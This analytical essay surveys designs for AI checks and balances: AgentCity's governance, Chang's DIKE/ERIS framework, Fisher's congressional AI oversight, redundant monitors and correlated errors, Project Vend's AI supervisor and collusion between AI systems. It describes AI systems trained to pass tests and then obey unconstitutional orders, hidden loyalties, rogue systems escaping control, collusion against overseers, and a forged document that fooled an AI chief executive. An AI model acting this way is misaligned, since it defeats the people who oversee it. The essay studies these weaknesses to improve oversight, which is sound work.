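If the budget is 100, an established agent with a reputation of 0.8 and a capability match of 0.9 that bids 70 scores 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.552. A newcomer with the same capabilities starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it would have to bid 29 or less to win. This scoring protects the economy from unknown agents but favours incumbents. A separate rule limits concentration, but it would still let one producer do about 63% of all the work, and on the published formula the limit stays close to that level however many competitors join.

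The winning agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates its work, so that it cannot rewrite the log later. Two independent scorers compare its behaviour with its usual pattern, and a large deviation automatically freezes the task. Software verifies results that have one correct form, several agents repeat high-value tasks, and humans settle contested results.

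Punishment follows a chain of ownership in which every agent has a human owner on record, and any tool or agent it creates inherits that owner. A human panel with a quorum of at least five can freeze agents, take the money their owners have put at risk and lower their reputations. The same panel can amend the constitution whose breaches it punishes, which is close to the union of judge and legislator that Montesquieu warned against.

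Panel members also stake money, to make bribing them expensive. With seven members and a project worth $7 million, each member stakes $1 million. An attacker would have to corrupt five of them, which would cost at least $5 million. An attacker who could take the full $7 million would still profit by up to $2 million, although Ruan and Zhang call such a bribe economically irrational.

The other two branches are also less separate than they look. The agents that vote on budgets and quality thresholds later bid for the work, so they have a shared interest in generous budgets and low standards. Agents that took part in the debate also know the history that the contracts are supposed to hide from whoever does the work. Montesquieu saw the same problem in Venice. Human control of the overall mandate limits how far the agents can go, but within those limits they set the terms of the work they later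 bid for.

### An experiment still without results

Ruan and Zhang claim that this structure turns individual accountability into collective alignment. They expect owners who face sanctions to correct or replace agents that misbehave. If most owners are reasonable, they argue, the agents as a whole will then act in line with human intentions without detailed rules imposed from above.

They designed an experiment to test this and registered their predictions in advance. In the main part, 200 agents share a limited pool of resources and work through ten projects of 25 tasks each, over 200 rounds. Of these agents, 60% are cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. The experiment compares four conditions, with ten runs of each.

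| Condition | How the agents are governed |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules or contracts |
| Emergent | Rules in the agents' prompts, without contracts to enforce them |
| Structural | Smart contracts that agents write and software enforces |
| Full | The same contracts, plus financial incentives and simulated human adjudication |

Halfway through, the experimenters disrupt the economy by adding ten free riders and a bloc of five agents that vote identically, removing twenty agents with high reputations, and declaring one finished project a failure, all at once. A second part varies the population from 50 to 1,000 agents, but compares only the baseline with the full system.

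The full system is predicted to complete more than 80% of its projects, and the baseline less than 40%. The software is predicted to detect at least 80% of voting blocs of five or more within two legislative rounds, and the cost of governance is predicted to grow more slowly than the population.

The April 2026 paper reports no results from these experiments, which were still running. Ruan and Zhang had completed only small pilots with mock contracts, which showed that the set-up was feasible. Ten runs per condition would reliably reveal only very large effects, and the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect is below 50%. The experiments might therefore show that some governance is better than none without showing which part of AgentCity makes the difference.

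Even if every prediction came true, the experiment would not test the most important link, which is whether real owners respond to sanctions by making their agents behave better. In the experiment, a program that follows fixed rules plays the human adjudicator, and malicious owners are out of scope. The experiment can show only whether a simulated system of sanctions improves results.

### Are reasonable owners enough?

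The system deters cheating only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If it catches half of all cheating and takes the whole stake each time, an owner who could gain $1,000 from a fraud must have more than $2,000 staked to be deterred. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that owners willing to lose money can keep misbehaving until someone detects them, but they assume that such owners are a minority.

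AgentCity gives votes to agents, not owners, so unreasonable owners can control most of the votes even when most owners are reasonable. Suppose 90 reasonable owners have one agent each and 10 unreasonable owners have 20 each. The unreasonable owners are 10% of all owners but control 200 of the 290 votes, or 69%. Each agent requires a deposit, which makes running many agents expensive, but this deters poor manipulators more than rich ones.

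Reasonable owners can also produce a bad result together, as with overfishing. Ruan's earlier companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), lists among the main dangers of agent economies that individually aligned agents may drift into collusion, which audits of single agents would miss. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that individual alignment produces collective alignment. AgentCity's shared budgets and voting rules may help, but then the rules would produce much of the collective alignment that the argument attributes to accountable owners.

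Owners also may not know how their agents will behave among other agents. Fortune (2026) describes simulated societies that turned out very differently depending on the underlying AI model. Agents running on Google's Gemini committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini committed two, but their society lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival. Sanctions could still push owners towards better models, which is how Ruan and Zhang expect accountability to work, but owners would be learning from harm that had already happened.

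*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan, 2026) tested whether AI agents write good rules for themselves. It compared rules that agents chose by debate and voting with rules found by an evolutionary search. The 180 simulations covered a coordination task, a trading market and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that the game multiplies and shares out. The evolved rules did significantly better where agents had to act together, but neither method helped in the market. In thirty debates, the agents never proposed giving up some of their own payoff to punish free riders, a remedy that the evolutionary search reliably found.

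The omission matters because human groups rely heavily on sanctions. According to Ruan and Zhang, experiments by the political economist Elinor Ostrom found that people sharing a resource reached 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions. AgentCity partly compensates for the agents' reluctance to punish by having humans set the stakes and the thresholds for a freeze.

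Rules imposed from outside can fit badly when conditions change. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the public goods game so that every 100 paid in returned only 75 to the group, the evolved rules still forced agents to contribute and gave the worst results of any method. The rules that agents had debated suited the new situation better. This gives some support to AgentCity's compromise, in which humans set the penalties and agents write the rules for particular tasks.

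### Who checks the clerks?

Four system-provided agents, called clerks, run AgentCity's procedures. The Registrar records who each agent is and who owns it. The Speaker runs the debates, the Regulator supplies evidence to the voters and inspects the process, and the Codifier turns approved proposals into contracts. Clerks cannot vote, propose rules or put up stakes, and foundational contracts limit what they may do.

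The clerks still have a lot of influence. A Registrar that accepts false owners undermines all punishment, which depends on correct ownership records. A Regulator can change the result of a vote, without voting, by leaving out an inconvenient failure. The final comparison between proposal and contract would catch a Codifier that changed a budget, but no similar check exists for evidence the Regulator left out. Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy and leave compromised clerks to future work.

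*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a different kind of checker with the same problem. A continuously updated computer model of a building stands between AI agents and the heating or electrical equipment, and blocks any command that breaks the rules. Because the model can be wrong, Ghoroghi treats it as another institution to govern. Someone has to audit it, it has to report its margin of error, and people need a way to appeal when it wrongly blocks or permits something. AgentCity would need similar arrangements for its clerks. Ghoroghi defends imperfect checkers on the grounds that a flawed court is still very different from no court, and the same defence applies to the clerks.

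AgentCity has strong means of enforcing its checks, because software can block a forbidden action and freeze a suspect task without waiting for a human. The incentives are mostly financial. Owners and panel members stand to lose money, but the clerks have no stake, so their honesty depends only on how their developers built them. Ruan and Zhang accept that nothing in the design can stop the human panel and a majority of the agents if both go wrong.

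Ruan's companion paper places an important check earlier, with independent verifiers examining a result before the system releases it or takes any irreversible step. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a body run through blockchain voting. Ruan works through an example of settling payments across borders but does not implement it. Ruan and Zhang both work at the NetX Foundation, and the companion paper describes an economy that runs on NetX's own blockchain and token, so they are also promoting a product.

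### Chang's writer, censor and challenger

*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) uses three branches on a much smaller scale, to control what a language model writes. The model that produces the text is the executive. A second component, DIKE, sets and applies ethical limits, and Chang calls it the legislature. A third, ERIS, is the judiciary, and it challenges DIKE's decisions in light of local culture.

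Developers usually teach a model good behaviour by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Chang compares this to a game of Whack-A-Mole, because suppressing one fault doesn't address its causes. He also worries that such training can damage the model's knowledge. His framework leaves the writing model unchanged and corrects its text afterwards.

DIKE places a text on a scale of behaviour, for example seven levels from despair to joy, based on the emotions in it. An administrator decides which levels are acceptable. If a text falls outside them, DIKE proposes a revision and ERIS argues against it. They debate for twelve rounds, each more conciliatory than the last. The program controls this with a "contentiousness" setting, which starts at 90% and is divided by 1.2 before each round, and it ends the debate when the setting drops below 10%. If the two still disagree, human moderators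 decide.

In a later presentation, *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, Chang gives an example. A user writes that men normally greet friends by kissing them on both cheeks, and DIKE flags the sentence as inappropriate. ERIS supplies the context that the user is in France, where this is an ordinary greeting, and the system approves the sentence with a note on the cultural context.

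The main reported result concerns only DIKE's ability to classify texts. Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so he used love letters instead. On 24 test letters, DIKE was 11.3 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 working without examples, a difference of about three letters. The correct answers were averages of ratings by five students, Gemini and GPT-4, so GPT-4 was scored partly against its own ratings.

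These figures do not show that the branches restrain each other. Chang reports that the debate stage sent 5% of cases to humans and made judgments less subjective, but does not report how often ERIS corrected a mistake or led DIKE to abandon a sound decision. A low escalation rate could mean that the two usually reach the right answer, or that they agree too easily.

The procedure makes easy agreement more likely. ERIS can hold out and send the case to a human, but it disagrees because it is instructed to. Unlike the defence in a real court, it is told to become more agreeable in each round, because the contentiousness setting falls whether or not DIKE has answered its objection.

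The comparison with government is also loose. DIKE applies the limits and rewrites text that breaks them, so it does more of an executive's work than a legislature would. ERIS is like a defence lawyer, since it argues one side and cannot give a ruling. All three components serve the system's operator, who sets the limits. AgentCity at least tries to divide power between people with different interests, while Chang's framework divides the work of a single principal. Chang's framework may reduce careless censorship, but it could not restrain an operator who wanted to censor.

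### AI systems for the branches of human government

AI systems can also reinforce an existing division of power by working for separate branches of a human government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why this may become necessary. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an illegal order or report it. A leader who replaces these people with AI systems loyal only to the leader no longer needs their cooperation. Formal checks on power then also have to prevent the abuses that they could have refused to carry out or reported.

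Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, expects AI to strengthen the executive most, because human labour already multiplies the executive's power far more than Congress's. To restore the balance, Fisher proposes giving every member of Congress AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole as much computing power as the executive. Congress's systems would read everything that the executive's AI systems receive, think and produce. If they found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. The government's AI would also have to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers and federal employees must. Fisher wants AI for the courts too, but says much less about how it would work.

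Congress already has a weaker version of this oversight. A 1978 law placed inspectors general inside federal agencies to report illegal activity. Congress has no system for hiring and managing them, so it left that to the executive, which can abuse the arrangement. AI inspectors would need little management, and their numbers could grow with the executive's own AI workforce. Fisher suggests that both branches vet them for impartiality. This would give the executive a say in choosing its own inspectors, which Madison wanted to keep to a minimum.

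Fisher illustrates the system with a story set in 2030. A president orders the FBI's AI to build a case against his political opponents, and it refuses. He then says he suspects one rival of terrorism, and a North Korean AI forges evidence of bribery. Congress's AI reviews the president's orders in a sealed environment, to protect state secrets, and passes only suspicious ones to a small group of senators, who approve about $10,000 of computing for a closer look. The case reaches an automated court hearing, where an AI defender shows that the records of the companies involved do not match what their AI systems should have done, and the president has to back off.

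In his second attempt, he asks Congress to approve a new AI for the executive. North Korea's AI has secretly trained it to behave well in tests and to accept unconstitutional orders afterwards. In response to a North Korean cyberattack, Congress then shifts computing power to the executive for defence, which leaves less for auditing the new system. A million citizens eventually pool their own computing power and discover the deception. Even in Fisher's optimistic story, equal computing power is a fragile safeguard, because an emergency can remove it just when Congress needs it.

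Fisher's design also has Congress's AI find misconduct but leaves stopping it to the senators, who see only what the AI flags. If the AI misses something or fails to report it, nobody in Congress will know. Suspending payments is also a blunt measure, because cutting off the executive's computing could shut down national defence and public services. Congress might therefore hesitate to do it, which is the weakness Madison saw in an absolute veto. And a president who controls the data centres and an automated army might keep using the computing without paying for it.

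Oversight also depends on politicians' motives, and legislators from the president's own party may prefer not to investigate, however good their AI is. Forethought's recommendations would help by spreading access widely. Representatives of all major parties would receive information about the most capable systems and how people use them. If a planning or persuasion system could not be safely released to the public, trusted outsiders would get the same access to it as the head of state. A governing party could still refuse to act on a warning, but it could not easily hide the warning from the opposition.

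Forethought proposes that no one person should command enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or require approval from several senior officials, and courts might be able to veto unlawful ones. A veto over individual orders is easier to use than Fisher's power to cut off computing, because a court can stop one illegal operation without shutting down the rest of the army. But someone has to build these limits into the systems before a crisis, and Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. Safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, such as contract conditions that the supplier enforces technically, are likely to last longer.

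Rules for AI will sometimes be ambiguous. One solution is to train AI systems to follow a committee's interpretation, as officials follow a court's, but Forethought warns that the committee could then stage a coup. If a supreme court today claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would probably ignore it, whereas an army of AI systems that always deferred to the court would obey. Forethought suggests that AI systems could instead predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define.

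Separate branches also offer little protection if their AI systems share a hidden allegiance. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him or her, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they help build. If a legislature bought its AI inspectors from the same company that supplied the executive branch, it would be relying on them to expose a loyalty they shared.

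## Rival systems and the problem of shared faults

A legislature worried that the executive's AI has a hidden loyalty could buy its inspectors from a competing company. Division by duplication extends this idea to whole systems by having rivals with similar powers watch each other. Supporters expect rivalry to give these systems the motive to check each other that Madison looked for, and similar strength to give them the means.

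### Reciprocal accountability

David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, would like AI systems to compete as opposing lawyers do, each looking for faults in the others that humans might miss. He calls this reciprocal accountability. In his part of *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson and Godwin, he argues that people usually picture advanced AI as the property of a few companies and governments, as something that spreads everywhere like an invasive species, or as a single all-powerful ruler, and he thinks all three end badly.

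In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) argues that the most powerful AI systems have to be separate individuals, because systems under one company's control cannot be real rivals. They also need rewards, such as memory and processing power, for exposing each other's faults. Systems that grow and behave well could earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, which would keep any of them from outgrowing the rest. Brin admits that this last part could be tricky.

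He also wants people to demand identification from AI systems before doing business with them. Without it, a system caught cheating could return under another name.

Brin expects some systems to cheat anyway, and points out that markets, courts and science also work imperfectly. The rewards he proposes give systems a motive to report faults, but a system that earns computing power for every accusation will make a lot of accusations, so the rewards have to depend on a judge confirming the fault. Brin agrees with a reader that competition needs rules and referees. Rewards also don't help with faults that a system cannot detect.

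### Watchers that watch each other

*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, takes existing society as its model. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players* (Foresight Institute), argues that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, because people and institutions together solve problems that none of them could solve alone. AI systems with many different goals could join it, as long as they could get what they want only through voluntary exchange, and nobody would have to decide which goals are good. Each system would be small compared with the rest, so it would gain more from upholding the common rules than from breaking them. The arrangement could break down if one system grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

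The book's precedent is the United States Constitution. Its checks made government slower, which the chapter considers a fair price for avoiding tyranny.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe a defensive network of automatic monitors that would look for biological weapons and weapons built with nanotechnology. Each monitor would also watch the others, and the network would take immediate physical action against any that malfunctioned. Humans would learn nothing about the people under observation unless someone crossed a tripwire agreed in advance. The design would be public, and all parties would deploy it at the same time.

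Monitors built to one public design would share its bugs. Peterson and colleagues therefore make secure software a precondition for the scheme, though they doubt that the world will adopt it quickly. They think engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but a multi-trillion-dollar software industry is already built on insecure systems. An attacker who could break into an operating system shared by several rival AI systems might take over all of them at once, however different their goals.

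Under a 2026 proposal meant to avoid common designs, separate organizations would build several extremely powerful AI guardians with similar abilities, sharing nothing in their development or training. The guardians would monitor each other, and several would have to agree to any important action. They might also be able to shut each other down, though this could lead to escalation. No guardian would have to be perfectly aligned, as long as their faults were not perfectly correlated.

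*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an ecosystem of developers usually puts more effort into looking for faults than a single organization does, which should make it harder for a deceptive AI to fool everyone. This argument and the proposals above all assume that the systems' faults are not strongly correlated. Even a modest correlation can remove most of the protection.

### How much a shared cause matters

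Suppose three systems each have a 0.1 probability of failing in a given period. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, a hundred times less often than any one system does.

Now suppose that a fifth of each system's failures come from a single shared cause, such as an error in training data that all three developers used. The cause strikes with probability 0.02 and makes all three systems fail. When it does not strike, each system still fails by itself with probability 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082. The probability that all three fail is now

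0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.021.

Four-fifths of each system's failures are still independent of the others', yet joint failure is about twenty times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. Adding more systems hardly helps, because the risk of joint failure is at least 0.02 even with ten or a hundred of them.

| Harm occurs if | Independent failures | A fifth from a shared cause |
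|---|---|---|
| all three systems fail | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| at least two fail | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| at least one fails | 0.271 | 0.241 |

The last row shows that duplication adds danger when any one of the systems can cause a catastrophe alone. If three systems fail independently, each with a 0.1 chance per period, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, almost three times the chance for a single system. Shared causes slightly reduce this risk, because failures that happen together leave more periods with no failure.

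Duplication helps when harm requires all or most of the systems to fail, for example when several must approve a dangerous action before anyone can carry it out. It increases the risk when each system can do the harm alone and the others cannot stop it in time.

With a defender and a provider, some harms occur only if both systems fail, while others occur if either one does. Suppose the provider does something dangerous with probability 0.1, and the defender fails to stop it with probability 0.1. Harm then occurs with probability 0.01 if the two failures are independent, and about 0.027 if a fifth of each system's failures come from a shared cause. But the provider cannot restrain the defender, so it does nothing to reduce the chance, *a*, that the defender misuses its force. With independent failures, the total risk is *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.01. The pair is safer than a provider alone only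 if *a* is below about 0.09, or about 0.075 with the shared cause. If people need both protection and provision, two independent systems that each break down with probability 0.1 will leave them without at least one 19% of the time.

### Can the others overpower a rogue?

When one system goes wrong, the others can often stop it, but only if they are strong enough together. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post by quevivasbien, models this with *n* systems, each given a random capability and some probability of going out of control. The others can shut down an out-of-control system if their combined capability exceeds its own.

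Whether adding systems helps depends on how well they combine their capabilities. If they cannot cooperate at all, their combined capability is only that of the strongest system, and nobody can stop it. Adding systems then doesn't help, and it does harm if more capable systems are more likely to go out of control, because the strongest of many systems will usually be more capable than the strongest of a few. If capabilities simply add up, more systems are almost always better.

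Between these extremes, the model divides the total capability of *M* cooperating systems by *M*^*c*, where *c* reflects how much capability they lose by working together. With *c* = 0.5, nine systems of capability 1 have a combined capability of 9/√9 = 3, so they can stop a rogue of capability 2 but not one of capability 4. Another factor accounts for the fact that escaping may be easier than catching, since a rogue can hide its intentions and choose when to act.

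quevivasbien then tried many values for these quantities, with an average probability of 5% that a given system goes out of control. When the systems had fairly similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe was, with 95% confidence, at most 15% for ten systems and at most 1% for 200. The figure for ten is less impressive than it looks. Under the same assumptions, a single system's chance of going out of control also has a 95% upper bound of about 15%, although ten systems may still do better on average.

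In quevivasbien's model, even with 200 systems, the chance of catastrophe was still quite likely to exceed 10% once capabilities had spread far apart, as they would after a long period in which each improvement multiplied a system's capability. quevivasbien concludes that redundancy is useful while superhuman AI is in its early stages but may quickly become less so. The model is optimistic because it draws the systems' capabilities independently and leaves out the possibility that rogue systems could help each other.

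### Twenty-seven programs, one million tests

Engineers faced the problem of shared faults long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. A related method uses two versions and treats any disagreement as a warning. In the railway signalling system around Gothenburg, Sweden, for example, the lights turned red if two separately written programs gave different results. This method works well where stopping is safe, but it gives no warning when both programs make the same mistake.

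In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

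Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-case trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three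 points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle containing them. Programs in different languages, written by different companies' models, made this mistake.

The average number of failures still fell with voting, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this difference comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. The worst groups of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the isolated failures of individual programs, but a majority that shared the circle mistake could outvote a program that had it right.

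Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why even completely separate developers end up with correlated failures. Let *b* be the chance that a builder makes a mistake in a particular case, and *t* the chance that a checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a mistake gets through is

average of *b* × average of *t* + the covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both systems, even if the systems have nothing else in common. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and each system has a 2% chance of failing on an easy case and an 18% chance of failing on a hard one. Each system then fails 10% of the time on average, so both would fail on 1% of cases if their failures were independent. The actual figure is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64%.

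Ghanem expects the covariance to be larger when both systems also share training data or a base model, because one system's typical output will then look normal to the other. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, and it has not yet been tested for a builder, a defender and an attacker together.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where the questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. If a checking model makes the same mistake as the model it checks, it will approve the wrong answer.

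Models from the same company or with the same architecture overlapped more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some pairs were unexpectedly close. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who chose these two models for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

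Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are legitimate, since good judges would also agree that certain applicants were unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates cannot count on the next to rank them more fairly.

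Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their score is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42. Independent models score 0. The full measure also uses the probability that a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

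Nine models also judged the free-text answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, and the effect remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

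Studies from 2026 found the same problem in other kinds of work:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
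- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures that extreme values distort less. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied groups of AI judges. Two judges that developers had trained from the same base model, with only the random starting point changed, had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In one dataset, removing a single cluster of similar judges corrected the majority's verdict in 150 of the 319 cases where it had been wrong.

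It is less clear that the problem gets worse as models improve. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues gave 12 models 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Part of the trend in the multiple-choice studies may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because accurate models will agree with each other whenever the key is wrong. But Nogueira and colleagues also found that failures overlapped more on unusual and extreme inputs, where people most need a second opinion.

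Their study also gives the best estimate of how much protection is left. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was 24%. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

These studies measured ordinary errors on random or fixed questions. None of them tested superintelligent systems, or systems with a motive to hide something. An attacker would search for inputs on which all the systems fail, so correlated errors are likely to do more damage in a conflict than these averages suggest.

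### A shopkeeper and its supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows what a shared weakness can do. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claudius, a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling things below cost. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and demanded reports, and financial decisions needed its approval.

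After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop all of the revenue from a sale, while a discount costs only part. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite Cash. The improvements are also hard to attribute to Cash because the models, tools and instructions changed too, and employees gradually got tired of asking for deals.

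Cash also missed a legal problem. An employee suggested a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were enthusiastically working out the terms until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. On some nights, the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence" when they should have been running the shop.

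According to Anthropic, Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same model. Anthropic also suspects that training them to be helpful made them act like friends who want to be nice. Cash had the power to refuse requests and targets that gave it a reason to, so by Madison's test it should have been an effective check. But a customer's request that seemed reasonable to Claudius usually seemed reasonable to Cash too.

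Two other changes worked better. Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which made its offers more realistic. A third agent took over custom merchandise, and Anthropic credits that agent's success partly to the clear separation between its job and Claudius's. The required research gave Claudius new facts, whereas Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same source.

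A supervisor also needs its own sources of information. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the same pair of agents, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, according to an account in To Vima. The reporters also staged a "boardroom coup" against Cash, using a forged document in which the board suspended the chief executive's authority. Claudius passed the document on, and Cash, which had no separate way to find out what the board had decided, accepted it.

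Andon Labs has continued to use AI managers. Fortune (2026) describes its later businesses, including a café, in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics.

### What independence takes, and what it costs

Buying AI systems from different developers protects against shared faults less than it seems to. In the larger of the two question sets that Kim and colleagues studied, a typical pair of models with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Sharing both a developer and an architecture added about 14 percentage points. Ghanem explains that different vendors usually train on much of the same public text and code. Early evidence from Goel and colleagues suggests that an unusual architecture may not be enough to prevent shared errors either.

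Greater independence would require different training data and, above all, different ways of checking. A mathematical proof, or a conventional program that tests code, does not share a language model's tendencies to err, so it can catch the kinds of fault it covers. Neither can detect that the specification itself is wrong. People can help find such errors, but only if they form their own view first. As Ghanem points out, a reviewer who has already read the machine's verdict is no longer independent of it.

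A well-chosen checker can catch more of the builder's mistakes than an independent one. In the earlier example, suppose the checker misses 18% of the mistakes in cases that are easy for the builder, but only 2% in the hard ones. It still misses 10% on average, but the share of cases that go wrong falls from 1.64% to 0.36%. Designers should therefore look for a checker that is strong where the builder is weak, which they cannot tell from its average test score.

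Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose a checker from the builder's family misses 5% of flaws planted by testers but 20% of the builder's, giving a ratio of 4. An unrelated checker misses 10% of each, giving a ratio of 1. The related checker would miss half as many flaws in an ordinary test, but it would let through twice as many of this builder's flaws. The measurement has limits with superintelligent systems, because testers cannot plant a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

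Independence is also expensive, because each system needs its own data, researchers and training runs. A developer that avoids the best public data may also end up with a weaker model, and the Colombian law study shows that a group with weaker members can do worse than its best member alone.

Separate development can also conflict with the need for rivals of similar strength. If developers share nothing, one may get so far ahead that the others cannot stop its system, as in quevivasbien's model. If they share their methods to stay level, as Bengio wants his network of defensive labs to do, they also spread any fault in those methods. Developers could reduce this conflict by telling each other about flaws they discover and sharing safety test results, while keeping their data and training methods separate. But labs can often learn something about a method from a warning about its flaws, and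 a lab that falls behind will want to copy whatever works.

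## Collusion between the systems

AI systems can fail to check each other even when they have no faults in common. Two systems with different training and aims may each gain more by cooperating with the other than by exposing it. Every design in which one AI system supervises another has to prevent such collusion, and writers on AI safety disagree about whether that is possible.

Drexler thinks designers can prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think systems capable enough to matter would probably collude.

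### Drexler's six conditions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler reprints his 2019 argument and adds that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and matches them with design practices he considers useful anyway.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Design practice |
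|---|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems | many systems | several systems propose competing answers |
| Defectors | plots that work without full participation | plots that fail if one system stays out | many critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similarity | shared histories and aims | different histories and opposed aims | separate roles for proposers and critics |
| Communication | free exchange between any two systems | a few narrow channels | each component exchanges messages only with those it needs |
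| Repetition | repeated decisions that others can observe | one-off decisions with little visibility | fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge | systems that all know these circumstances | systems that know little about their situation | training that gives each system only what its task requires |

The number of systems matters less if a few can carry out a plot alone. One honest critic can ruin a plot that needs all twenty critics of a plan to keep quiet. But if the plot needs only the three systems that control the money, the other seventeen add little protection unless they can see what those three are doing.

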